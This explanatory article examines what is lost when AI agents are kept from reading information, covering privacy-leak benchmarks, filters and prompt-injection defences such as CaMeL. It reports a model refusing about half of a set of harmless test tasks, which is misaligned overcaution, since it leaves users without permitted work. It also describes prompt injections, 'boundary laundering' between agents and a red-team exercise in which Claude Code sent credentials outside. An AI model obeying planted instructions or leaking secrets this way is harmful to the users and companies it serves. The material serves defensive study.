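# The capability cost of restricting what AI agents are allowed to know

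## What it means to restrict what an AI agent knows

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a search engine, an email account or a program that runs code. Many systems use several agents for one task, and their designers can choose what each agent reads. Withholding information can keep secrets from leaking and protect an agent from text that a stranger wrote to mislead it, but it can also leave the agent without a fact it needs. The capability cost of a restriction is how much worse the system performs the task than it would without the restriction.

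### Agents and their context

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in a program that runs a loop. The program sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model outputs a request, for instance to search a mailbox for the word "invoice". The program runs the search, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model for its next response. The loop ends when the model responds without requesting a tool. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from the company behind the Claude models, defines agents as large language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

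Context is everything the model can read when it decides on its next step: instructions, messages, documents, tool results, and any notes from earlier work that the program has reloaded. The quality of each response depends mainly on this material, according to *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026). The maximum length of the context is called the context window. On a long job, the program has to shorten the record to stay under that limit, and whatever it discards no longer reaches the model, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes. Agents therefore routinely lose information even when nobody intends to withhold it.

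An agent knows two kinds of information, where "knows" means only that the information can affect its output. The first is general knowledge the model learned in training, such as English grammar, how to write Python, and what an invoice usually looks like. The second is the information in its context, such as a particular invoice, the supplier who sent it, and that morning's bank balance. General knowledge is the same in every copy of a model and changes only when someone trains the model again. Context differs from agent to agent and from step to step, and the restrictions discussed here apply only to context. A model can sometimes infer a withheld fact by combining general knowledge with hints in its context, so withholding a document does not always hide what it would reveal.

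For larger jobs, an agent called an orchestrator often divides the task among subagents, each with its own context. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* compares subagents to browser tabs opened to follow a tangent without losing the main thread. A subagent may process tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments models read and write) and return a summary of one or two thousand. The subagent starts without the orchestrator's history, and the orchestrator never reads most of what the subagent read.

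### Context boundaries

A context boundary is a rule, enforced outside the model, about what information may enter a given agent's context. Each boundary is defined by the information it withholds, the agent it applies to, the mechanism that enforces it, and the process for lifting it.

Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation of a software kit for building agents, describes a limit on what subagents know that many developers get by default. A new subagent receives its own standing instructions, a message from the agent that started it, the project's instruction file and the definitions of its tools. The software that assembles its context withholds the parent agent's conversation, tool results and standing instructions. The parent can share more in two ways. It can copy a fact into its message, which is how the documentation tells developers to pass on file paths, error messages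 and earlier decisions. It can also start a "fork", a subagent that begins with a copy of the whole conversation, unless the developer has forbidden forks.

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) describes the same arrangement in its test systems, where each specialist agent starts with only the orchestrator's message, and classes it as a structural property of the software, "not a prompt-level convention". The software does keep the history out however the models behave, but a particular secret can still get through because the orchestrator is itself a model and could include the secret in the message it writes. This default keeps contexts tidy, but as a security measure it needs an added protection, such as a filter on the message or an orchestrator that never had the secret.

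Many agents have no deliberate boundary. An operating system gives each running program its own memory, so protected data that one program reads is not exposed to the next. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found no deliberate policy of this kind in current agents. Tools that an agent calls one after another all write into the same context, and any isolation is accidental, occurring when the program summarises an overlong record. An agent that opens the payroll file to check one figure may still have the file in its context when it writes its next email.

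### Permissions, training and instructions

Developers have other ways to limit an agent, and it is easy to confuse them with context boundaries.

Permissions on actions determine which tools an agent may call. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a subagent that reviews documents with tools for reading and searching but none for editing, so it can read every file but can't change any. A payment agent might be able to move money while reading almost nothing. The rule of least privilege, that each component gets only the permissions its task requires, covers both cases because permission to read is also a permission. A context boundary is the part of least privilege that concerns information. The agentic risk companion report to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists least privilege first among its ten principles.

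An agent's context can lead it to make a mistake even when every action it takes is of a permitted type. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) gives an example without an attacker. A user asks an agent to extract the tables from two PDF files and to open one issue (a kind of task ticket) in a named code repository. The extraction step returns all the PDF text as a single string, and the planning model may then mistake a table header for the repository's name. A general permission to open issues doesn't prevent this. Preventing it requires either limiting the permission to the named repository or keeping the PDF text out of the step that fills in the destination.

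A developer can remove knowledge in training by leaving material out of the training data, or by training a finished model to lose something it has learned. Both methods are much less precise than controlling what each agent can read, because they change the model for every user and every task. Neither can let one agent read a supplier's account number while preventing another from reading it, and the number was probably never in the training data.

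The easiest measure is to tell the model to keep a secret, or to ignore any instructions it finds in an email. The information then stays in the context, where it can still affect the output. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains that security engineers distrust this approach because a guarantee that rests on a model's behaviour is statistical and varies with the input. It gives the example of a hypothetical gatekeeper that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, which leaves 1% for attackers to exploit. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried a hundred times would have about a 63% chance of getting through. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) finds the same reasoning behind many recent designs, which build boundaries into the structure of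 a system instead of relying on prompts. An agent cannot disclose a document it never received, though it may still guess at the contents.

Structural enforcement does not determine where the boundary should be. The maker of a phone app knows in advance what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs, but an agent's task isn't known until the user types it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user asking an agent to comment on a particular issue that the work is done. The agent then needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent's needs change, and by then its context may contain text from strangers. Erasing the context would be safe, but it would also discard information the agent could have used.

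### Where the rules come from

Armies had to decide who should know what long before software engineers did. The War Department's *Safeguarding Military Information* (1939), a US Army regulation, said that no one was entitled to classified information "solely by virtue of his commission or official position". It limited access to those who needed the information for their duties "and to insure teamwork", as well as for training, planning and the maintenance of equipment, so coordination counted as a need that justified access. The regulation is an early written form of need to know, the rule that access goes only to those whose task requires the information. It is probably not the earliest, since it replaced others going back to 1924.

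Need to know works alongside classification levels and compartments. Levels grade information by how much harm its disclosure would do. The 1939 regulation had three levels. *Army Regulation 380-5* (1971), a CIA memorandum on the regulation's later history, dates the first appearance of "Top Secret" to March 1944. A compartment is a body of information open only to named people, regardless of anyone's general level of trust. During the Second World War, a reader cleared for Top Secret could not read documents marked "Top Secret Ultra" without also being cleared for Ultra, the intelligence that came from breaking enemy codes.

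Restricting knowledge also caused problems early on. In the wartime project to build the atomic bomb, the Army kept what the Los Alamos laboratory knew from the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where workers were learning to purify uranium. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in *Los Alamos From Below* that a colleague visited the plant and saw staff wheeling around a tank of uranium solution. They planned to handle the purified uranium the same way, and nobody had told them that it could set off a nuclear reaction. The Army had dismissed the danger because the plant would never hold enough purified uranium for a bomb. Its officers did not know that water slows neutrons, which makes a far smaller amount dangerous in solution, so they could not see that withholding this information was unsafe. Feynman went to Oak Ridge and insisted on explaining the physics, arguing that people cannot follow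 safety rules they do not understand. The engineers then redesigned the plant.

Feynman's other story is more famous but weaker as evidence. The young soldiers who ran the calculating machines at Los Alamos had finished three problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers meant. After Feynman got permission to tell them, they finished nine in three months. That is nine times the rate, but Feynman had also just replaced a manager who had stopped supervising, and the group had learned to run two or three problems at once. Telling the soldiers surely helped, since some of the new methods came from them once they understood the work, but we don't know how much of the ninefold gain it explains.

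Least privilege entered computing when many people began to share one machine. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting stored information. One of them, least privilege, was that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose was to limit the damage from an accident or an error, and they cited the military's need-to-know rule as an example of the same principle. Agent builders have since arrived at a similar rule. *Context Engineering* (2026) recommends giving an agent only what the current step requires, partly because every token takes money and time.

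### An invoice system

A company might use three agents to pay the invoices it receives by email. A reading agent opens the messages and attachments. A planning agent, the orchestrator, decides whether to pay each invoice, query it or hold it. A paying agent calls the bank's payment tool. The company also has a register of suppliers with their bank details, a set of purchase orders and contracts, its cash balance, and a file on suspected fraud. It has reasons to withhold some of this information from each agent.

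| Agent | What it works with | What the company might withhold | Why |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading agent | Incoming emails and attachments | Supplier register, contracts, cash balance, fraud file | Strangers write its input, and a planted instruction could make it send out whatever else it can read |
| Planning agent | Invoice details, purchase orders, supplier register | The original wording of the emails | The wording could carry instructions to the agent that approves payments |
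| Paying agent | Payee, account number, amount, date | Emails, contracts, the reasons for the payment | It can move money, so as little as possible should be able to influence it |

Such a planted instruction is usually called a prompt injection, which is text put in material an agent reads to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. Because the planning agent cannot read the emails, the reading agent passes it a few fixed details, such as the supplier's name, the amount and the account number. These details are a sanitised release, a reduced version of restricted information that is allowed to cross a boundary.

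Suppose an email that appears to come from a long-standing supplier asks for payment to a new bank account, today if possible. A note in the fraud file says that someone impersonated two other suppliers last month using similar wording. An accountant who saw all of this would telephone the supplier. In the divided system, the reading agent sees the email but not the fraud note. The planning agent sees that the account number differs from the one in the register, but has to decide what that means without knowing the request was urgent. The paying agent receives a payment order that looks routine.

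If the money goes to the impostor, the company may have suffered a coordination failure, in which the agents together had the information they needed but did not combine it. Or it may have suffered a judgement failure, in which one decision-maker misread its evidence because it lacked the context to weigh it. The planning agent's mistake could be described as either, depending on whether the fault lies in how the agents shared information or in how the planning agent read the changed number. A coordination failure calls for better exchange between the agents, and a judgement failure for giving a single agent more context.

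Removing the boundaries would bring back the risks in the table, since one successful injection could then reach both the supplier register and the payment tool. So the company needs to know how well each boundary protects secrets and blocks attacks, and how many invoices it causes the agents to mishandle. A boundary may do little harm to the agents' work, and may even improve it. *AOrchestra* (2026) tested subagents on 50 tasks from a benchmark for AI assistants, giving them either a bare instruction, the main agent's full context or a selection from that context. The subagents scored highest with the selection.

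The company also needs a way to notice when a boundary is doing harm. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that in a system that grants access only by explicit permission, a mistake tends to show up as a refusal, which people soon detect. But an agent that never receives a document gets no refusal. It works with what it has and usually produces an answer that looks normal. Information starvation occurs when a boundary makes an agent's decisions worse and nobody notices, including the agent. In the invoice system, it would look like a completed payment, and the company might first hear of it when the real supplier asks where the money is.

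## What withholding information does for confidentiality

A company that wants its agents to keep a secret can give them the secret and instruct them not to disclose it, or it can leave the secret out of their context. The argument for leaving it out is that this protects the secret better than an instruction does, because language models disclose secrets they hold even when told not to, and an agent cannot disclose information that never entered its context. There is good evidence for the first claim. The second has exceptions, because an agent can sometimes infer information it was not given.

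### Agents that pass on too much

For *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) wrote 1,000 tasks from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each task came with a file of private fields, typically 29, of which it needed about three. For instance, an agent that schedules an appointment needs the patient's name and preferred times, but not the diagnosis. They ran every task on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that delegated to a worker. They counted a leak whenever an unneeded field appeared in a channel they monitored.

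The paper lists seven channels through which private data can leak: final answers, messages between agents, data sent to tools, data that tools return, shared memory, logs and saved files. It measures three of them over 4,979 runs. In the two-agent systems, private fields leaked into the final answer in 27.2% of runs, into shared memory in 46.7% and into messages between agents in 68.8%. In 41.7% of runs, the final answer contained no private data but a message or memory entry did, so a company that checked only what users see would have missed the leak. Single agents leaked private fields into the final answer more often, in 43.2% of runs. Dividing the work reduced leaks in the final answer but added unchecked messages that often contained private data.

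In this study, a leak means breaking a rule about which agent needs which information. When a coordinator sends a worker a patient's whole medical record, no outsider has received anything yet, and a company that trusts all its agents and secures its logs might not mind. The models tested are also old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their results varied widely. Claude leaked into messages in 28.1% of runs and Mistral Large in 96.2%. The overall rate is uncertain too, because a smaller test of four agent frameworks, without attackers, found leaks in only 28–35% of runs. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacks in the main study, but their breakdown shows a rate of 69.3% in the tasks without attacks. The finding that messages leaked more than final answers is firmer, because it held for every model and in every field of work.

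Newer models still pass on too much private information. *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu et al., 2026) tested nine agents, including ones built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on business tasks with no attacker. On the 1,150 tasks written for the study, the agents scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing the work. Across the whole benchmark, they included about 51% of the private facts that should have been left out of support tickets, and about 35% of those that should have been left out of handoff notes. The agents had not seen the scoring rules, so these figures show how they behave by default, not whether they would follow the rules if given them.

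AgentLeak tests more directly whether agents obey privacy instructions. On a set of tasks without attackers, adding a privacy instruction cut leaks in final answers, which users see, from 48% to 19%, but it cut leaks in messages and memory only from 31% to 29%.

Models can also obey an instruction not to mention a secret and still reveal information about it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared, but a second model, shown two stories and asked which was written with a given secret, chose correctly up to 79% of the time, against 50% for chance. One model with the secret "lighthouse" wrote about an old man polishing a great lens at the top of a spiral staircase. When told to avoid every association with the word, most models avoided related themes so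 thoroughly that the guesser picked the wrong story more often than chance, which also reveals information about the secret. Short jokes leaked nothing, and most models' five-paragraph essays leaked little, so the effect is probably weaker in routine business messages than in fiction. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, found that models that refuse a direct request for a secret can still reveal it in ordinary output, and that firmer instructions can make this worse.

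### What an agent can work out for itself

Information theory gives a precise version of the claim that an agent cannot disclose what it never received. Let S be the secret, C the agent's context and O its output. If the secret can affect the output only through the context, then

I(S; O) ≤ I(S; C)

where I, the mutual information, is the average number of bits by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. So the output cannot reveal more about the secret than the context does. Withholding the document brings the right-hand side to zero only if nothing else in the context depends on the secret, and in a working company a great deal usually does.

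Suppose the company with the invoice system adds an agent that answers suppliers' questions by email. One of its 40 suppliers is under investigation for fraud. The email agent can see that there is an investigation but not which supplier it concerns, so each has a 1 in 40 chance of being the suspect. Over a month, it asks the planning agent for a payment date for every supplier. The planning agent refuses whenever a supplier's payments are on hold, which happens four times. Since the company would surely stop paying a suspect, each of those four now has a 1 in 4 chance of being the suspect. The purchasing department then shares a list of price disputes so that the email agent can answer questions about them. Three of the four suppliers are on the list, and the disputes explain their holds. The email agent's context now contains enough information to identify the suspect, although no single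 document does. Uncertainty about who the suspect is has fallen from 5.3 bits to 2, then to 0.

The company could have prevented this, but only by making the planning agent less useful. If the agent had answered "within 60 days" to everyone, its replies would have revealed nothing about the investigation, but they would have helped suppliers very little. Without the dispute list, the odds would have stayed at 1 in 4, but the agent could not have told three suppliers why their money was late.

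Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested whether a questioner could infer sensitive facts by combining data split among several agents. In one example, one agent could match customer numbers to names, another could match them to purchases, and a third held insurance claims. A questioner who consulted all three could learn that a named man with no diagnosed heart condition had bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test. When the agents simply reasoned step by step about each question, agents built on two of the three models tested refused only 31–39% of the sensitive questions. The questioner started with a correct plan for querying the agents, so this is close to a worst case.

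Asking the agents to consider what the questioner might be trying to learn raised refusals to 89–97%, but cut success on harmless questions from 64–76% to 53–62%. Letting the agents pool their records of past questions and giving each a veto achieved the best balance, blocking 86–90% of sensitive questions with 66–70% success on harmless ones. An agent that sees only its own compartment can't tell when its answer would reveal something sensitive if combined with other agents' answers, so this defence against leaks between compartments required sharing some information between them.

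A single agent with a long memory can combine facts in the same way. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, wrote 288 cases in which a sensitive fact follows from several past conversations but from no single one. For example, one conversation might include an appointment date, another a booking code, and a third a directory entry showing that the code stands for a counselling programme. The researchers gave the agent an ordinary task, such as writing a packing list. With six memory systems, the agent stated the whole sensitive fact in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, compared with 22.9% when it could read every conversation in full and none when it could read no history. In 207 cases, they replaced the names and identifiers that linked one record to another but left the service, place and date in view. Disclosure fell from 15.0% to 1.9% with one memory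 system and from 16.4% to 7.7% with another. Deleting a list of sensitive values therefore gives incomplete protection, since the sensitive part may be the link between them.

Information can also travel down a chain of agents without any agent sending it directly. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) considers agents that each hold private data and pass on only their results. The data still influence each result, the next agent builds on it, and the leakage can accumulate. One remedy is information-flow control, which labels each piece of data, keeps the label when data are combined, and restricts where labelled data may go. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) surveyed privacy protections for agents in *Agents That Know Too Much* and found that only information-flow control covers both combination across sources and inference across conversations.

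### Instructing compared with withholding

Yang and colleagues also compared several protections on the same cases, using a small open model and two memory systems, A-Mem and MemGPT. Even the unprotected version included a short instruction not to volunteer private facts.

| Protection | A-Mem: secret disclosed | A-Mem: task completed | MemGPT: secret disclosed | MemGPT: task completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
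| None added | 14% | 20% | 11% | 18% |
| Fuller privacy instruction | 13% | 20% | 6% | 21% |
| Personal values masked before the model reads them | 0% | 5% | 0% | 7% |
| Only the most relevant record supplied | 0% | 13% | 0% | 16% |
| Linking names and identifiers replaced | 6% | 19% | 1% | 21% |
| Answer checked by a second model before release | 0% | 28% | 0% | 28% |

The fuller instruction made no clear difference to disclosure with A-Mem but roughly halved it with MemGPT. Masking the values stopped disclosure entirely, as expected, but the model then completed fewer tasks than the 13% it completed with no history. AgentLeak reports a similar tradeoff on a separate set of tasks. A filter that removed unneeded fields from messages and memory cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, whereas the privacy instruction had barely changed them. With the filter, task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%.

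So withholding secrets protects them better than instructing the model to keep them, and how much capability is lost depends heavily on how selective the filter is. Checking the answer did even better in the table, although most of the gain in completed tasks came from tasks that required the model to leave out unrelated personal details. Such a check also has to cover the channels through which secrets can leak. In AgentLeak, a filter on final answers cut leaks in those answers from 48% to 1% but did not affect the messages between agents.

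### Contextual integrity as a filter

A selective filter needs a standard for what may pass. Many designers take this standard from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004. Under this theory, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of its setting. *Say Something Else* (2026) distinguishes this idea from secrecy and control. Five parameters describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information is shared).

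*AirGapAgent* (2024) applies the theory to an agent that books a restaurant table. The agent may give the user's name, phone number and allergies, but no other health conditions. When it shares an allergy, the sender is the agent, the recipient is the restaurant, the subject is the user, the type is dietary health information, and the transmission principle might be that the restaurant uses the information only to prepare the meal. If the agent sent the same fact to the user's employer, only the recipient would change, but the flow would no longer fit the norms.

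Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, turn this into a design with a filter between two agents. A long-lived agent holds the user's profile and never deals with outsiders. When the user asks for a trip to Paris, a data minimiser decides which parts of the profile the trip requires and releases only those to a short-lived agent created for the task. If the minimiser finds a release hard to justify, the system can ask the user first. The short-lived agent deals with airlines and hotels through a firewall that checks every message. Another filter checks the results it returns, and the system then discards the agent.

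The filter can also follow an explicit rule. *Minim* (2026) scores each element on a screen for how much the task needs it and how sensitive it is, then keeps, reduces or removes it. On 662 test cases, this cut the leakage of irrelevant information by about 90% compared with showing the agent everything, while passing on roughly 12% of the elements.

It is hard to know what information a task needs. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists this as an unsolved problem for requests in ordinary language, and people often disagree about what violates their privacy. The problem looks more manageable for fixed business procedures. Hu and colleagues gave two annotators a written guideline and a stated purpose for each tool, and the annotators agreed on 93% of their decisions about which tool could receive which fact. A personal assistant that frequently gets new kinds of requests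 has no such guideline.

### Limiting the damage of a compromised agent

Filters make mistakes, and attackers sometimes take control of an agent, so it matters how much one failure can expose. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in 2026, divides risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while wider access has raised the possible damage. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, and now it routinely grants that access. If damage is proportional to the data an agent can reach, an agent that fails half as often but can reach ten times as much data has five times the expected loss.

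Withholding information from an agent reduces the damage from a failure, whatever the cause. Anthropic gives the example of passwords and keys that never enter an agent's sandbox, the closed environment it works in. They cannot leak from the sandbox, whether through a careless user, an attacker or the model itself. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a tester tricked an employee into giving a harmful prompt to Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In 24 of 25 attempts, Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The request came from the user, so the model's safeguards had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on what the agent could read and where it could send data would have prevented the leak.

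Anthropic's office agent, Claude Cowork, runs its code in a virtual machine that holds no credentials and can see only the folders the user has shared. An outside party still found a way to get files out through a connection that the product needed to keep open, but the restricted access limited which files were at risk.

Withholding information matters more when a system has several agents. Lahjouji and Colaco note that agents often hold broader permissions than any single task requires, and Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2025) warn in *Terrarium* that an attack on one agent can spread to the rest. The internal leaks in AgentLeak therefore matter even where every agent is trustworthy today, because each needless copy of a medical record is one more place to steal it from. Armed forces have the same problem with people, as the leaks by Chelsea Manning and Jack Teixeira showed. The boundaries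 around the invoice system's reading agent limit this kind of theft and help keep planted instructions away from the payment tool.

Isolation can also hide an agent from the people responsible for it. Companies' security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic responded by letting administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but this does not let them watch the agent live.

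## Letting an agent plan without seeing untrusted data

An agent that processes emails, web pages or uploaded documents has to handle text that a stranger may have written to control it. Since 2023, researchers have worked on a design in which the model that decides what to do never reads that text. In most tests, this design stops nearly every attack, but agents built this way fail at more of their ordinary tasks.

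### How prompt injection works

A language model receives its instructions and the data it works on as a single stream of text, and nothing in that text reliably marks which parts it should obey. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes an assistant whose owner asks it to summarise the latest emails, one of which contains an instruction to delete the whole mailbox. The model may simply summarise that instruction, or it may respond with a request to delete the emails, which the program around it would carry out as if the owner had made it.

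Developers can train a model to ignore such instructions, or put a filter in front of it. Both measures reduce successful attacks, but they rely on a model recognising text written to avoid detection. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attackers defeated a combination of two such defences every time, and twelve others about as easily.

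### A planner and a reader

Willison proposed splitting the assistant into two models. A planner takes the user's request and has the tools. A reader handles text from outside and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes information between them. It stores each email and each of the reader's answers under a name such as VAR1, and gives the planner only the name. The planner can ask for a summary of VAR1 and have the result shown to the user without any of the text entering its context. Willison allowed the controller to give the planner an actual answer only when it comes from a short fixed list of options, such as "invoice" or "complaint", because the controller can check that the answer is on the list.

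Willison called this solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and makes the assistant clumsier. Two years later, Google DeepMind published a more developed version called CaMeL, in which the planner writes a complete program before any outside text arrives.

Suppose the head of accounts asks the invoice system to pay today's invoices if they match a purchase order, and to hold the rest. The planner has this request and a description of the tools, and might write:

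```
for email in emails_received(today):
    invoice = reader(email, "order number, amount, account number")
    order   = find_order(invoice.order_number)
    account = supplier_register(order.supplier)
    if invoice.amount == order.amount and invoice.account == account:
        pay(account, order.amount)
    else:
        hold(invoice)
```

The planner's work is now finished, and the controller runs the program. In the earlier version of the invoice system, the planning agent read the supplier's name, amount and account number before deciding what to do. Here the planner doesn't read even those. If an email contains an order to send the supplier register to an outside address, the reader may well try to obey it, but the reader has no tool for sending anything, and the program has no step that sends the register. A compromised reader can at most return false details.

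False details can still do harm. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes "branch steering", in which an attacker uses misleading data to push a program down a dangerous path that the planner wrote for other circumstances. For instance, a false order number might get a real supplier paid for goods that have not arrived. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) treats the same limit formally. The split stops injected tool calls, but it does not stop injected content in a value that the plan uses. In one of the paper's examples, the plan is to answer an attacker's email using the user's private notes. The reader copies the notes into the reply, and the program sends it as planned.

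The design therefore needs a checker that examines each tool call before it runs. A careless planner might have written the payment step as `pay(invoice.account, invoice.amount)`, which sends money to whatever account the email lists. The checker could block that call under a rule that account numbers must come from the supplier register.

Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, use a similar case to show why a list of permitted tools isn't enough. A user asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a particular bill, and a message from elsewhere substitutes another account. The tool and the amount are correct, so the checker has to know where the account number came from. Removing this check from their system raised the share of successful attacks in one test from 5.1% to 24.0%. The check can't help if the attacker has deceived the user. In a separate test, all five unauthorised calls that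 got through came from a task in which the user's own request said the attacker's account belonged to a new landlord.

### Information-flow control

To know where a value came from, the software has to keep a record as data move and combine. Ordinary access control decides who may open a document. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that information-flow control also governs what happens to the contents afterwards.

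Kolluri and colleagues describe the usual scheme. Each piece of data carries an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of the people allowed to read it. If the system produces z from x and y, then z takes the stricter label in each respect:

- z is trusted only if x and y are both trusted.
- readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If accounts and purchasing staff may read an email, and accounts and legal staff may read a contract, then only accounts staff may read a summary of both. The summary is also untrusted, because a stranger wrote the email.

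Two rules then cover most tool calls. Under the trusted-action rule, an agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision or its important details. Under the permitted-flow rule, it may send data only to people on the data's list of readers. For tools that only send data out, meeting either rule is enough.

The planner's context has a label too. Once the planner reads one untrusted email, everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted, and every later payment breaks the trusted-action rule. The planner can avoid this by storing the email in a variable without reading it. In CaMeL, what the tools return can affect the plan only through branches already written into it. Fides, a system from Microsoft researchers, lets the planner open a variable if it needs to, but the planner can then no longer act without approval.

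Applied strictly, these rules would block even the careful invoice program, because the email supplied the order number and so influenced which supplier the program looked up. A designer might accept this because the email can only select an account that is already in the register. But whether that is acceptable is a judgement about the business that can't be made from the labels alone.

### Why protecting each agent did not protect the system

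*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where an orchestrator delegates work to subagents. Attacks could still succeed even when every agent had its own planner and reader.

The weak point was the message from one agent to the next. A subagent treats the agent that calls it as its user, so its planner reads the message as a trusted request. Suppose the orchestrator's program inserts a supplier's note into a message telling the paying agent to pay an invoice. The orchestrator's planner never saw the note, but the paying agent's planner reads it as part of its instructions and may add a step described in the note. The untrusted text has become trusted by passing between agents, even though each agent followed its own rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". In their demonstration, an instruction planted in a database of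 job applicants made a notification agent send the applicants' details to an outsider.

They also proved that the problem is hard to avoid in any hierarchy of two or more agents where at least one tool returns untrusted data and users can ask an agent to pass one tool's result to another tool. If the agent with the untrusted tool has a subagent, some request will make the agent include the tool's result in the subagent's instructions. If it has a parent instead, some request will make the parent include the result in its next instruction to the agent. This clearly illustrates the broader point in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) that individually safe agents can combine into an unsafe system.

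The remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each call to a subagent into a message and a set of named values. The subagent's planner reads the message, but only its program can open the values. The software rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. This keeps instructions separate from data at every level of the hierarchy, although the current software can miss some indirect dependencies.

### What the isolation achieved and what it cost

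Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models under three arrangements: no isolation, isolation within each agent, and isolation both within and between agents. To measure security, they built MultiAgentDojo from an existing prompt injection test, dividing its office, banking, messaging and travel tools among two to four subagents under an orchestrator. Each model faced 949 cases containing an attack. To measure the effect on ordinary work, they used AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks such as finding which sensors on a cooling machine could reveal an overheating compressor. They used 112 of its 141 tasks because the data needed for the other 29 did not exist.

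| Model | Attacks succeeding: no isolation | Attacks: each agent isolated | Attacks: also between agents | AssetOpsBench tasks completed: no isolation | Tasks: each agent isolated | Tasks: also between agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
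| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 79.5% | 57.9% | 54.7% |

Isolating each agent cut successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%, and the remaining attacks all succeeded through boundary laundering. Keeping the separation between agents as well cut successful attacks to 0.0%. But isolating each agent lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Keeping the separation between agents lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for those two models.

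The additional drop in scores from the stricter version is less certain than these averages suggest. GPT-4.1 lost another 16 points, while two models improved slightly. With 112 tasks, each score has a margin of error of roughly 6 to 9 points, so a difference of 0.85 could easily be chance. On MultiAgentDojo's own harmless tasks, isolating each agent lowered scores by 23.5 points, about the same as on AssetOpsBench, but the stricter version lowered them by a further 8.7.

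Peters-Gill and colleagues see an imperfect trend for more capable models to lose less performance. GPT-5.5 fits the trend well, but Fable 5 doesn't on AssetOpsBench, where isolation within each agent lowered its score by 21.4 points, about as much as it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's. On MultiAgentDojo, Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because the setting resembled a security test. On the other 45, its success rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4% with each agent isolated, and the stricter version did not lower it further.

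All these tests ran without the checker's rules about data, so the figures show the effect of protecting the plan, not of stopping a false account number from reaching the payment tool. A company that added the rules would block more attacks, but its agent would probably fail some more tasks.

### Two causes of lost performance

Most of the failures happened because the planner committed to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can read in an email that an invoice replaces one sent last week, then cancel the earlier payment. A planner that never reads the email can only handle this if its plan already includes a step for it. Simple steps also become harder. The planner has to write code that extracts the amount from a tool's response without having seen a response, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the output format to every tool. They regard this as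 a one-time job for each set of tools.

Some AssetOpsBench tasks failed because the system accepted substituted data without checking it. When a subagent could not find readings for the requested machine or dates, it returned readings for a similar machine or nearby dates. The orchestrator's program, written before the reply arrived, used these readings as if they were the ones requested. In the invoice system, a search for the March purchase order might return February's, and the program might compare the invoice with that. The final answer looks normal even though the data is wrong. This is a case of information starvation because the isolated planner cannot notice the mismatch.

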